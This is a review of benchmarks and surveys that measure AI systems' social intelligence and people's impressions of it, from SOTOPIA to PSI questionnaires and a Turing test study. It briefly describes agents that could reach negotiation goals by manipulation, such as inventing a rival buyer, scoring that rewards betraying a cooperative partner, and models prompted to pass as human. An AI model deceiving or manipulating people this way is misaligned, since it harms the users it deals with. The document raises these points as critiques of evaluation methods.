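2. **Characters and private goals.** Each player gets a character with a personality, an occupation and a secret. Each also gets a goal that the other can't see. The buyer's goal is to pay $80 and the seller's is to get $90. How much they know about each other depends on their relationship, so strangers see nothing of each other's profile, while friends see everything except the secrets.
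3. **Conversation.** The players take turns. At each turn a player can speak, make a gesture, do something physical, stay silent or leave. The episode ends when somebody leaves or after 20 turns, which is enough for people to finish most of the tasks.
4. **Scoring.** A judge reads the transcript and rates each player on seven dimensions.

The tested model can play one character while another language model or a person plays the other. The judge can be a group of people or GPT-4.

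| Dimension | Range | What the judge rates |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the player achieved its private goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether it behaved naturally and in character |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether it learned something new and important |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether it kept its secret |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship got better or worse |
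| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether it broke norms or laws |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What it gained or lost |

According to *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), the overall score is the plain average of the seven dimension scores. This average is hard to interpret because a seller who stays perfectly in character but sells nothing can score the same as one who gets his $90 but speaks unnaturally. Believability also depends partly on the impression a player makes, so it doesn't purely measure tested competence.

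To check the AI judge, Zhou and colleagues also had people rate 200 episodes. The people agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.503, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). GPT-4's scores could substitute for the human ones on some dimensions, especially goal completion, money and relationships, but matched them poorly on others. For episodes played by models, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the human ones was 0.22 for secrets and 0.33 for both knowledge and social rules. GPT-4's scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a model keeps secrets. The reliability of AI judges matters even more when developers train models on their scores, as *SOTOPIA-π* did with GPT-4's ratings.

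GPT-4 performed best of the four models in the original study, but it achieved its goals significantly less often than people did on a set of especially hard scenarios. The models also tended to give away secrets and break social rules, and their results depended strongly on their partner.

### Outcomes written in advance

Researchers don't need a judge to score the model if they decide beforehand where each choice leads. For *SOCIALEVAL*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) hired screenwriters to write 153 branching stories in Chinese, and then translated the stories into English. The model plays the protagonist, for instance a boy who wants to escape bullying. At each turning point it picks one of two or three written lines, and its choice determines the next episode. A typical story has nine or ten possible plot lines, and the protagonist achieves his goal in only one or two of them.

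The researchers also tested whether models could recognise the skills involved. In these questions the model reads an episode and picks the line that shows a particular ability, such as persuasion.

Of the 19 models in the main comparison, DeepSeek-R1 narrowly beat OpenAI's o1 at reaching the goal. But the best model result was 24 percentage points below the human average in Chinese and 17 points below it in English. At recognising the right skill, the best models were only 3 to 5 points behind. So again the models came much closer to people at answering questions about social behaviour than at steering a situation towards a result. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the human figures come from 20 graduate students and only 14 stories in each language.

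Chen and colleagues found that the models tended to choose kind and positive lines even where these led to failure. A low score may therefore mean either that a model misjudged the situation or that it identified what would work but chose a kinder line. This problem is worse in stories whose goals involve manipulating or harming someone. The result also depends on the screenwriters' opinion of what would work on a bully.

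### Real conversations

*SI-Bench* (Huang, Zhao and Gao, 2025) uses 2,221 real conversations from a Chinese social networking app instead of invented scenes. Each ends with a message that is hard to answer, such as a hint, a sarcastic remark or a test of commitment. The model analyses the other person's motives and feelings, plans a strategy and then writes the next message. It also writes a reply without any analysis. Three annotators scored eight models on 312 of the conversations, giving 0, 5 or 10 points for each part, and compared the models with a graduate student in psychology.

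Gemini 2.5 Pro analysed the situation better than the student, averaging 8.0 to the student's 5.7 on the other person's motivation and 9.1 to 7.0 on their emotional attitude. But the student wrote better replies, scoring 6.4 to Gemini's 5.9. Most of the other models were at least a point behind the student. Gemini's lead in analysis may come partly from length, since the models wrote longer and more detailed analyses than the student and the scoring rewarded depth.

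For all eight models, the annotators more often preferred the reply written without an analysis first. The analysed reply won 31% of the comparisons for Claude Sonnet 4 and 49% for GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning makes replies worse. In one of their examples, a model decided to "shift the topic" and then did so far too literally. However, the average scores fell for only five models and rose for Claude Opus 4, Qwen-2.5-Max and GPT-4o. The student also did slightly worse after writing out an analysis.

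The conversations are real, but the test ends with the model's reply, so it doesn't show how the other person would have reacted. Annotators score the replies using a guide that gives 10 points to those that actively guide the conversation and convey charisma, and 5 to those that are appropriate but passive. That standard may suit people getting to know each other on an app, but it would be strange for a chatbot helping somebody answer her sister.

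### Partners who are hard to understand

In SOTOPIA, both players normally say what they mean. *Social Veil* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scenarios but makes the partner harder to understand. GPT-4o-mini plays the partner and is instructed to do one of three things: be vague ("it might work, you know what I mean"), follow different cultural conventions ("we'll think about it" means no), or let emotion crowd out the information. The study ran 180 episodes with each kind of partner and 180 with an ordinary one.

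The judge, GPT-4o, gave scores from 1 to 5 on most of the SOTOPIA dimensions and on two new ones, including how well the two players understood each other by the end. Across 120 episodes, its scores on the new dimensions correlated with human ratings at about 0.8.

When GPT-4o-mini was also the model under test, its mutual understanding score fell from 4.6 with the ordinary partner to 1.8 with the vague one. Its goal completion score fell much less, from 7.6 to 5.6 out of 10. The other three models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-8B) showed a similar pattern. On average, the vague partner reduced mutual understanding by 58%, and the emotional partner reduced the relationship score by 49%.

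Xuan and colleagues told two of the models to ask clarifying questions and to paraphrase what they heard to check their understanding. With the vague partner, Qwen2.5-7B's score for mutual understanding barely changed, going from 1.91 to 1.90. Training the model on successful conversations raised the score to 2.15, still far below the 4.45 the model reached with an ordinary partner.

All four models are small, so these results don't show what a leading model would do. How much of the drop comes from the tested model is also unclear. The difficult partner's instructions include tactics that block understanding, such as withholding confirmation, so even a skilled person might fail. The fairest comparison would have people do the same task with the same partners.

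### Arguments that changed someone's mind

*PERSO* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) uses the partner's own judgment as the criterion. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, others argue against it, and the poster awards a "delta" to a comment that changed their mind. For each of 200 discussions, the model saw the original post and two comments, and had to pick the one that had earned a delta. In a separate task, it saw the post and one comment, and predicted what the poster would believe, feel and intend in the next reply.

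Qwen-3.5-397B was the best model at picking the successful comment, with 76%. Three people who tried a sample of 20 discussions averaged 60%, and the best of them got 75%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best model at predicting the poster's reaction, with 83% for beliefs, 59% for emotions and 80.5% for intentions. The best human scores were slightly higher, at 85%, 65% and 85%. The human tests had too few people and items to show whether models or people are better, since one more correct answer on the first task would have raised a person's score by 5 points.

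The comparison between models is more informative because each model judged all 200 discussions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro predicted the poster's beliefs almost as well as any other model (80%), but it picked the successful comment only 62% of the time, less often than the much smaller Gemma-12B. Apparently, a model can predict well how someone will react to an argument and still be poor at telling which of two arguments will persuade them.

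Successful comments were on average 56% longer, so a model could do fairly well by preferring the longer one. When the researchers removed the 33 discussions with the most unequal lengths, all models did slightly worse, but their ranking hardly changed.

Zamani and colleagues call the choice between comments a test of behavioural intelligence. It is closer to a test of literal theory of mind as Riemer and colleagues define it, since the model predicts which of two existing arguments worked without having to produce one. Of the benchmarks described here, only those by Zhou and colleagues and by Xuan and colleagues require the model to write its own messages and then deal with the partner's response.

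### Easy partners, manipulation and prompts

A simulated partner may be easier to deal with than a person. Language models cooperate readily with each other, as van Duijn and colleagues note in their review, and a seller with a reasonable buyer doesn't need much skill. The drop in scores with difficult partners supports this objection.

Using artificial partners weakens good results much more than bad ones. A model that can't adapt to a partner who always plays rock will hardly do better with one who changes strategy. But if a model negotiates the price it wants from another chatbot, that tells us little about how it would do with a stubborn person. Xuan and colleagues' difficult partners are somewhat closer to real people, although a model told to be upset may not behave much like an upset person.

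A more serious worry is that goal completion can reward manipulation. The man with the antique chair might get his $90 by inventing a second buyer. Xuan and colleagues point out that an agent can reach its goal by brute force and damage the relationship on the way. Regret has the same problem. Riemer and colleagues also tested models on a version of the prisoner's dilemma where two players who cooperate get 8 points each, and a player who betrays a cooperating partner gets 10. A model that cooperates with a partner who always cooperates has a regret of 2 per round, so it scores worse than a model that betrays that partner.

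Riemer and colleagues accept that people will not want an AI system to exploit them, and argue that this makes it more important to measure whether it could. That is a good reason to run such tests, but a high score is not always a good result. SOTOPIA addresses this by also rating relationships and social rules. This works only if evaluators report these ratings separately, because a large gain can make up for a broken rule in the overall average.

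The results also depend on the prompt. Mixtral correctly predicted 97% of its partners' moves in rock, paper, scissors when the researchers took its prediction from the probabilities it gave each move. When they asked it to reason step by step first, it predicted only 34% correctly, about the same as guessing. GPT-4 did take turns in the concert game once the prompt told it to predict the other player's choice before making its own. So a model may fail one of these tests only because of how it was prompted.

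When choosing a chatbot, it makes sense to test it with the prompts its users will actually write. If it considers the sister's feelings only when reminded, it won't consider them for most users, because most won't remind it.

The effect of the prompt is a clue to why models fail. Van Duijn and colleagues list three possible explanations for the gap between knowing and doing. The model may lack the ability, have it but not use it unprompted, or represent the other person's beliefs internally without using them to choose its actions. They suggest that models may use what they know about other minds mainly when a situation looks like a theory-of-mind problem. This fits GPT-4's behaviour in the concert game, but not that of Llama-3, which played badly even when it knew its partner's next move. To decide between the explanations, researchers could change a model's internal representation of its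 partner's beliefs mid-game and see whether its next move changes. Van Duijn and colleagues know of nobody who has tried this.

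## What people credit AI systems with, and how it is measured

A benchmark score measures how a model responded to a story or interacted with a partner. Researchers have to ask people what they believe the model can do, and a small change in the question can mean the answers measure something other than that belief.

Attributed social intelligence covers only people's beliefs about a system's social abilities, such as whether it can notice that someone is upset or work out what they will do next. Questionnaires about chatbots and robots often also measure whether people like and trust the system, how human it seems to them, and whether they think it has feelings or consciousness.

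Suppose a car dealer's website has a sales chatbot. It infers from a customer's short replies that the price worries her and that she is embarrassed to say so, and it suggests a cheaper model before she asks. The customer concludes that it reads people very well, so she attributes social intelligence to it. But she doesn't like it, because she feels pushed, and she doesn't trust it, because it works for the dealer. It doesn't seem human to her, since it answers within a second and numbers its points, and she thinks it has no feelings. Her small son loves and trusts his toy dog and believes it is lonely in the cupboard, but he doesn't expect it to notice when he is sad.

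These attitudes overlap. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,000 interactions between people and language models. How warm a model seemed and how well it seemed to understand the user's point of view predicted both trust and how humanlike people found it. How competent it seemed predicted trust but not humanlikeness.

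Believing that an AI system has an inner life is also different from believing that it is socially skilled. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) distinguishes crediting a model with intelligence, such as reasoning and planning, from crediting it with experience, such as emotions and consciousness. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 67% of 300 US residents in one survey attributed some level of consciousness to ChatGPT, but this figure doesn't measure how many of them thought it was tactful.

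A scale's name is a poor guide to what it measures. The "competence" scale in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) consists of the statements that the chatbot is intelligent, capable and effective. These aren't specifically about social ability, and a user could agree with all three about a good route planner. The perceived empathy scale in *Watching AI Think* (2026) includes "The chatbot considered my mental state", which describes something close to a social ability, and "The chatbot sympathized with me", which some users will read as a statement about feelings.

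Even a well-worded rating is only evidence of what someone believes. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that people who say a chatbot is conscious may believe it or may just be agreeing with the statement without believing it. The same doubt applies to people who tick "agree" next to a statement about a chatbot's social skills. Their later behavior, such as acting on the chatbot's reading of a message, would be better evidence.

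### The Perceived Social Intelligence scales

In *Measuring the Perceived Social Intelligence of Robots*, Barchard, Lapping-Carr and colleagues (2020) developed a questionnaire specifically for robots' social abilities. They could not simply adapt one written for people, because such questionnaires leave out abilities that nearly everyone has but many robots lack, such as telling a person from a chair or remembering having met somebody before.

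The result was 20 Perceived Social Intelligence (PSI) scales. Each has four statements, and raters mark their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5.

| Group | Scales | Sample statements ("This robot...") |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | Social competence | "has strong social skills"; "is socially clueless" (scored in reverse) |
| Identifying people | Three: humans, individuals, social groups | "notices human presence"; "remembers who people are"; "knows which people are together" |
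| Processing social information | Nine: recognising, adapting to and predicting people's behaviour, thoughts and emotions | "can figure out what people think"; "knows what to do when a person is emotional" |
| Social presentation | Seven: friendly, helpful, caring, trustworthy, rude, conceited, hostile | "enjoys meeting people"; "is honest"; "thinks it is better than everyone else" |

The Perceived Social Intelligence (PSI) Scales measure how socially intelligent a robot seems. *Perceived Social Intelligence (PSI) Scales Test Manual* (Barchard, Lapping-Carr and colleagues, 2018) warns that this impression will often differ from what the robot can do. A robot that nods occasionally may seem to agree with a speaker even though it can't process language. Raters therefore report how much they agree with each statement, not how accurate it is.

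Because the instructions read "What is your impression of this robot?", a rating may overstate what the rater believes. A rater who knows that an engineer programmed the robot's nods may still report that it gives the impression of listening.

The social presentation scales also go beyond ability, covering whether the robot is honest, which is close to trust, and whether it feels concern for people in distress, which is close to an inner life. Following the manual, researchers can calculate one total for the seven presentation scales and another for the remaining 13. The second total is the better measure of attributed social intelligence as defined here. The manual also suggests using the scales for software such as Siri, by replacing "This robot" with the program's name.

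### Five robots

To try out the scales, Barchard and colleagues showed 296 US adults five videos, each one to three minutes long. In one, a small humanoid robot called NAO does community service for shoplifting batteries and then steals more from a friend's bike light, which causes a crash. The table gives average scores on three PSI scales and a separate likability scale, all of which run from 4 to 20.

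| Robot and what it does | Social competence | Adapts to people's behaviour | Trustworthy | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragonbot, a toy dragon, tells stories with children | 15.0 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 18.5 |
| Robovie, a large humanoid, asks a woman to lie for it | 14.7 | 14.6 | 12.9 | 17.4 |
| NAO steals batteries | 12.2 | 13.1 | 9.3 | 12.4 |
| PR2, a large, boxy humanoid, stacks blocks with people | 10.4 | 15.8 | 13.3 | 14.8 |
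| A robotic ottoman invites people to put their feet up | 9.8 | 13.0 | 12.1 | 15.1 |

NAO was the least trusted and least liked of the five robots, but raters thought it more socially competent than PR2 or the ottoman. PR2 got the highest score for adapting to people, which fits its video, where it changes its plan when its human partner does something unexpected. The raters seem to have judged each quality separately rather than just giving each robot a general mark.

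The two robots that talked, Dragonbot and Robovie, scored best on most scales. It isn't clear why, because the robots also differed in body, setting and story, and everyone saw the videos in the same order. Speech may have given the robots more chances to show skill, or it may simply have impressed people.

### Seeming skilled and seeming nice

Barchard and colleagues then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of scales whose scores rise and fall together. They analyzed the 20 PSI scales together with six older scales of how people perceive robots, and found three groups, or factors, which they named Mind, Behavior and Social Presentation.

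The Mind factor contained all six scales about people's thoughts and emotions, as well as overall social competence. The Behavior factor contained the scales for noticing people and for recognising and adapting to what they do. The Social Presentation factor contained trustworthiness, helpfulness and likability, along with rudeness, conceit and hostility, which counted negatively. A scale's loading is the strength of its link to a factor. Overall social competence had a loading of 0.80 on Mind and 0.17 on Social Presentation, while trustworthiness had a loading of 0.22 on Mind and 0.74 on Social Presentation. The correlation between Mind and Social Presentation was only 0.27.

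Perceived skill and pleasant presentation were largely separate, but the "friendly" and "caring" scales loaded on both. "Friendly" had loadings of 0.53 on Mind and 0.47 on Social Presentation, and "caring" had 0.67 and 0.46. Barchard and colleagues suggest that a robot may need some social skill before people can tell that it means well. People may also infer skill from friendliness, in which case a warm chatbot that guesses could seem more skilled than it is. The correlations can't show which explanation is right.

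The two kinds of scale also predicted different things. The table shows each kind's average correlation with other ratings, ignoring the sign.

| | Nine scales of processing social information | Seven scales of social presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Overall social competence | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Wanting to meet, befriend, live or work with the robot | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Positive feelings about the robot | 0.39 | 0.32 |
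| Negative feelings about the robot | 0.05 | 0.27 |

How well a robot seemed to process social information was almost unrelated to whether it aroused negative feelings. Wanting contact with the robot was related to ratings of both its information processing and its presentation, slightly more so for presentation. The same people gave all these ratings in one sitting, so someone who enjoys robots may have marked everything higher. Nobody checked whether the raters later chose to spend time with a robot.

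### The Godspeed questionnaire

Robot researchers also use an older questionnaire, Godspeed, which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009. It has five scales: anthropomorphism (how humanlike the robot seems), animacy (how alive it seems), likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. Raters place the robot on a five-point line between two opposite words, such as "artificial" and "lifelike".

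None of the five scales measures how socially intelligent people think a system is. The closest is perceived intelligence, which covers competence, knowledge, responsibility, intelligence and sensibility, according to *How Voice and Helpfulness Shape Perceptions in Human-Agent Teams* (2023). People might rate a chess computer highly on most of these even if they credit it with no social intelligence.

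The scales also overlap. *Warmth and Competence to Predict Human Preference of Robot Behavior* (2020) describes a factor analysis with 215 participants in which several anthropomorphism items fit better with animacy, and vice versa. Likeability and perceived intelligence were mostly separate factors, but in another analysis that Barchard and colleagues cite, their scores correlated at 0.71. A robot that people like will therefore probably also be rated as intelligent on this questionnaire.

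### Cronbach's alpha

Papers that use such scales nearly always report Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency. It shows how closely people's answers to the items of a scale go together. *Cronbach’s Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items* gives the formula for its standardized version:

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

Here k is the number of items and r̄ is the average correlation between them. If four items have an average correlation of 0.5, alpha is 2 / 2.5 = 0.80. The PSI scales had alphas between 0.75 and 0.94. The social competence scale had an alpha of 0.92, which by this formula means an average correlation of about 0.74 between its four items.

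Researchers want a high alpha because it means that answers to the items are consistent and that chance affects the total less. But alpha can also be high because the items mean nearly the same thing. A rater who agrees that a robot "is rude" will almost certainly agree that it "is impolite".

A long scale can also reach a high alpha with loosely related items. Twenty items with an average correlation of 0.2 give an alpha of 4 / 4.8 = 0.83. *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* therefore calls internal consistency necessary but not sufficient for showing that a scale measures a single thing. For example, the total of all the PSI scales has an alpha of 0.96 even though the scales fall into three factors.

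Alpha doesn't measure the robot's ability, because the formula uses only the raters' scores. Suppose three people watch the robot that nods without understanding language. The first gives it 5 on all four social competence items, the second gives it 3 on all four, and the third gives it 2 on all four. The items correlate perfectly, so alpha is 1, even though the robot doesn't understand language and the raters disagree about its social competence.

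The test of workplace conflicts that five chatbots took has lower internal consistency (alpha) than any of the PSI scales, but it compares the chatbots' answers with an expert key. The PSI scales measure impressions and have no key, and a higher alpha doesn't show that those impressions are correct.

Researchers still have to read a scale's items, even when its alpha is acceptable. In *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), Godspeed's perceived safety scale at first had an alpha of −0.27, because one of its word pairs ran in the wrong direction. Reversing that pair raised alpha to 0.72, which many researchers would accept. The study dropped the scale anyway, because pairs such as "agitated" and "calm" have little to do with whether people feel safe.

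### What 200 Americans thought in April 2026

Most of this work is about robots, but people now encounter AI mainly as chatbots. Mathur and colleagues surveyed 200 US adults online in April 2026. Half used a chatbot every day, and 72.5% had never used a robot.

Of the participants, 89% said they had interacted with an AI agent they perceived as socially intelligent. In 97% of these cases, the agent was a chatbot. Participants then thought of the most advanced AI agents they knew and rated eight statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One statement was that current AI agents have social intelligence; 63.5% agreed or strongly agreed, 22% were neutral and 14.5% disagreed.

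The gap between the two percentages means that at least a quarter of participants had encountered an agent that seemed socially intelligent but did not agree that current agents are socially intelligent. Perhaps they didn't think one good conversation justified a general claim. Either number would be accurate in a headline, so it matters which question people answered.

The other seven statements were about particular qualities. The table shows how many participants agreed with each statement and how strongly ratings of it correlated with the rating of social intelligence.

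| Current AI agents... | Agreed | Correlation with "have social intelligence" |
|---|---|---|
| recognize and respond appropriately to human emotion | 62.5% | 0.636 |
| feel natural and human-like | 57.5% | 0.560 |
| are pleasant and sociable to interact with | 80% | 0.555 |
| understand what is ethically right and wrong | 50.5% | 0.549 |
| build rapport and trust with humans | 60.5% | 0.530 |
| take initiative and offer useful assistance | 63% | 0.467 |
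| act with purpose and follow their own intentions | 34% | 0.367 |

The weakest correlation was with the belief that AI agents act on their own intentions, which only a third of the participants held. Many people evidently credit AI with social intelligence without believing that it has intentions of its own. Here too, liking differed from attribution, since at least 16% found AI agents pleasant but did not agree that they are socially intelligent.

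The strongest correlation is harder to interpret. Before the first question, every participant read a definition of social intelligence as the ability to "recognize, understand, and respond appropriately to human emotions and behaviors". The statement about emotion nearly repeats that definition, so anyone who read it carefully would tend to give both statements the same rating. The definition screen also mentioned evaluating the morality of one's actions, which may have strengthened the link with ethics. Mathur and colleagues acknowledge that the definitions may have shaped the answers. A study could measure this effect by giving half the participants no definition.

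Participants also described in their own words what had made an agent seem socially intelligent, or what would convince them that one was. Two of the researchers developed and tested categories for these answers, and Claude Opus 4.7 then did most of the sorting.

| Ability | Participants who named it |
|---|---|
| Managing the flow of a conversation | 36% |
| Communicating like a human | 31.5% |
| Understanding the current situation or what the user wants | 30% |
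| Recognising emotions | 29.5% |
| Expressing empathy | 27% |
| Offering help unprompted | 25% |
| Doing the task well | 23.5% |
| Following social norms | 14.5% |
| Remembering earlier sessions | 12% |
| Expressing emotions of its own | 9.5% |

Recognising emotions ranks only fourth, even though the definition mentioned it. Ethics isn't among the categories, which supports the suspicion that the definition prompted people to think of it.

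Participants counted a wide range of behaviour as social intelligence. One had sarcastically thanked a chatbot for bluntly worded bad news, and the chatbot apologised for its tone. Another was impressed that Alexa knew her order history and favourite music. A third praised a chatbot for listing the steps of a refund dispute and adding, unasked, when to expect a reply. Only the first example clearly involves understanding a person, and Alexa's knowledge could come entirely from stored data. Two participants rejected the idea that AI can be socially intelligent, and one of them explained that a robot cannot feel.

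People who credited AI with more social intelligence were also more willing to use it. Participants imagined services such as a chatbot that alerts hospital staff when a patient is in distress. The instructions told them to assume that the agent performs at least as well as an average human, so doubts about performance should not have mattered much. On a scale from 0 to 1, willingness to seek out such services averaged 0.75 among those who strongly agreed that AI has social intelligence and 0.29 among the 16 who strongly disagreed. General enthusiasm for AI might explain both the belief and the willingness.

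Two hundred people on a paid survey site aren't a representative sample of the US public, and Mathur and colleagues don't claim that they are. Participants also had different systems in mind, depending on which AI agents they considered the most advanced.

More importantly, the researchers didn't test any system, so the 63.5% may have been right about all, some or none of the abilities. Sixteen participants worried that users might overestimate an agent's social understanding, but the survey can't show whether anyone did. Mathur and colleagues recommend that evaluations separate the social intelligence an agent reliably demonstrates from what users attribute to it.

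### Ratings after a real conversation

Asking people to rate a conversation they have just had makes the ratings more specific, and it can change the result even when the chatbot's words stay the same. In *Investigating Perceptions of Social Intelligence in Simulated Human-Chatbot Interactions*, Mariacher, Schlögl and Monz (2021) wrote sentences for three shopping chatbots, one meant to be authentic, one clear and one empathic. When 55 students read the sentences on paper, they rated the empathic chatbot's as the most empathic. Then 18 people shopped for shoes, flights and groceries with the three chatbots, which a researcher secretly operated using the same sentences. They gave the empathic chatbot the lowest score for empathy.

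The shoppers mainly wanted to finish quickly, and many doubted that any chatbot could be empathic. With only 18 people, the ranking could be due to chance, and expectations have changed since language models arrived. Even so, a reader's reaction to a sentence may not predict how a customer will react to it while shopping.

Suh, Le and colleagues (2025), in *SENSE-7*, collected ratings from people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. Over about four weeks, 109 employees of a large technology company had 695 conversations about things they needed help with, from writing tasks to a conflict with a friend. Each used one of four chatbots, which ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2, without knowing which. After each conversation they rated every reply, and then the chatbot as a whole, on seven aspects of empathy:

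- understanding the user's feelings
- understanding the user's point of view
- responding appropriately
- showing a wish to help
- showing interest
- considering the user's circumstances
- remembering what the user said earlier

The seven aspects describe behaviour that users can observe, so they are closer to social abilities than the word "empathy" suggests. Average ratings of the whole conversation ranged from 3.83 for remembering to 4.13 for responding appropriately, on a five-point scale. The seven ratings had an alpha of 0.94, so users who rated a chatbot highly on one aspect usually did so on the others. Suh and colleagues still recommend keeping the aspects separate. Of the replies that users rated on all seven, 8% were good in one respect and poor in another.

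Conversations with a single poorly rated reply were rated 0.66 points lower overall, after controlling for the chatbot, the topic and the user's characteristics. This is a large difference when most ratings are near 4. One poor reply may lower the user's overall impression, or conversations with a poor reply may have been worse in other ways too.

Before the study, the participants answered ten questions about AI in general, such as whether it is dangerous or will improve their lives. Only two answers predicted how they later rated the conversations. Those who trusted AI more gave slightly higher ratings, and those who were more interested in using it every day gave slightly lower ones, perhaps because they expected more. With 109 people, the study could easily have missed weaker links. None of the ten questions was about social abilities, so we still don't know how well an opinion like the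 one in Mathur and colleagues' survey would predict a rating after a conversation.

The higher averages don't show that AI makes a better impression in use than in the abstract. The questions differed, and the participants in SENSE-7 were technology workers who were already fairly positive about AI. Another 42 people started conversations but didn't complete the study, and those who were unimpressed may have been more likely to drop out. Its chatbots were also much older than those Mathur and colleagues' participants would have known in 2026.

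Ratings after a conversation have the advantage that everyone is judging a known system on something it has just done, but they don't measure what the system understood. One participant credited a chatbot with considering the request from several perspectives because it had added a disclaimer that its examples were simplified. Another marked replies down for not including videos, which the participant had never asked for. The ratings also correlated at 0.62 with whether users felt that their task had succeeded, so they may partly reflect satisfaction with the result rather than perceived empathy.

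To find out whether users overestimate or underestimate a chatbot, we need to measure their beliefs in the same units as the test, for example by asking them to predict how many messages it will read correctly. Neither kind of rating does this. If users rate a chatbot 4.1 out of 5 for understanding people's feelings and it correctly reads 70% of their messages, we can't tell whether they think too much or too little of it.

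## What changes people's ratings when the ability stays the same

Researchers can't subtract a percentage score on a test from a rating on a five-point scale, but they can still check how closely ratings follow ability. They keep the system fixed, change only what people see of it or hear about it, and check whether the ratings change. If they do, something other than ability caused the change. Experimenters have scripted a robot's answers, told a language model to write like a teenager, and put different authors' names on the same message.

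### A robot with a script

Sturgeon, Palmer and colleagues (2019), in *Perception of Social Intelligence in Robots Performing False-Belief Tasks*, showed 60 adults a video of the robot NAO taking a version of the Sally–Anne test. In the video, a woman puts a ball under a cup and leaves the room, and a second experimenter moves the ball under a bag. The robot correctly says where the ball is now and where it was when the woman left. When she comes back, the robot has to say where she will look. Each participant saw one of two endings, assigned at random. In one, the robot points and correctly says that she will look under the cup. In the other, it says she will look under the bag.

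The researchers wrote both answers in advance, so the robot had no theory of mind in either video. Participants rated it on eight of the Perceived Social Intelligence scales.

The right answer on the false-belief task led to higher ratings of the robot's ability to recognise, predict and adapt to people's thoughts, and to predict their behaviour. These are roughly the abilities that such a task is about. The right answer also led to higher ratings for identifying individuals, which the task didn't test. Based on the paper's test statistics, this difference was about 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.9 for predicting people's thoughts and 0.6 for adapting to them.

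The robot in both videos had already answered a question about the moment one of the two experimenters left. Both groups therefore had much the same evidence about whether it remembered which experimenter had left, as it arguably must to say where she will look.

The groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of how well the robot recognised and adapted to people's behaviour, or of how alive it seemed. According to the paper's discussion, the robot with the right answer scored higher on overall social competence, but the only test reported for that scale compares women with men (women gave higher ratings). The experiment therefore supports an effect on ratings of several specific skills, but leaves open whether one right answer makes a robot seem more socially competent in general.

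Some change in the ratings was reasonable because the viewers didn't know about the script. Suppose a viewer thinks the robot is equally likely to be able to track beliefs or to be guessing between the cup and the bag. A robot with the ability always answers correctly, and a guessing robot does so half the time. The probability that the robot has the ability therefore rises from 1/2 to 2/3 after a right answer and falls to zero after a wrong one, so a wrong answer should change the ratings much more than a right one.

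The video stopped before the robot's last answer so that viewers could predict it. Although the robot had so far only reported where a ball was, 45 of the 60 viewers expected it to answer correctly. The researchers collected ratings of its general intelligence before and after the task, and these rose after a right answer and fell after a wrong one. The researchers collected the social ratings only afterwards, so we can't tell whether the right answer raised them or the wrong answer lowered them.

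### Judges who are looking for a human

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 Turing test games with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each game, a judge exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes. Both tried to convince the judge that they were human. The judge then chose which one was human and gave a reason. If judges couldn't tell the two apart, they would choose the system about half the time.

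All the language models had instructions to convince the judge that they were human. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Llama-3.1-405B also had a persona, an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture. This character mostly writes fewer than five words at a time, never ends a sentence with a full stop, uses some slang and doesn't know much about the world. The table shows how often judges picked each system as the human.

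| System | All games | Undergraduates | Online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

The persona doubled how often judges chose GPT-4.5 over a real person, to almost three times out of four, even though the model was the same. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA with either group of judges.

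The persona changed how the model wrote, so these judges, unlike the robot's viewers, were reacting to a real difference in behaviour. But GPT-4.5 is unlikely to have understood people better just because it left out full stops. Jones and Bergen did not test its other social skills with and without the persona, so it is unknown how much, if at all, the persona changed them.

The judges relied mainly on social impressions. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour and the like in 50%, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Their most common reasons for a verdict were how a partner wrote, such as making a typo (27%), and how the conversation flowed (23%). One judge was 87% confident that GPT-4.5 was the human because it "had human vibes" and the other partner "had human imitation vibes".

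Seeming human is different from seeming socially skilled. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic, or because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Judges who picked a partner because it didn't know something were right more often than most. Jones and Bergen describe the Turing test as a test of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence. GPT-4.5's 73% win rate therefore doesn't mean that 73% of judges would trust it to interpret a message from their sister.

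### Is a persona a social skill?

People adjust how they talk depending on who they are with, and doing this well is part of dealing with people effectively. On this view, the persona let GPT-4.5 show a skill it had not used under the plain instructions, and did not distort the judges' impression of the model.

Jones and Bergen similarly see no real difference between what the model can do and what the prompt makes it do, since developers could train a model to behave this way without the prompt. They also argue that superficial tricks alone can't explain the result, because in every game the model had to seem more human than an actual person.

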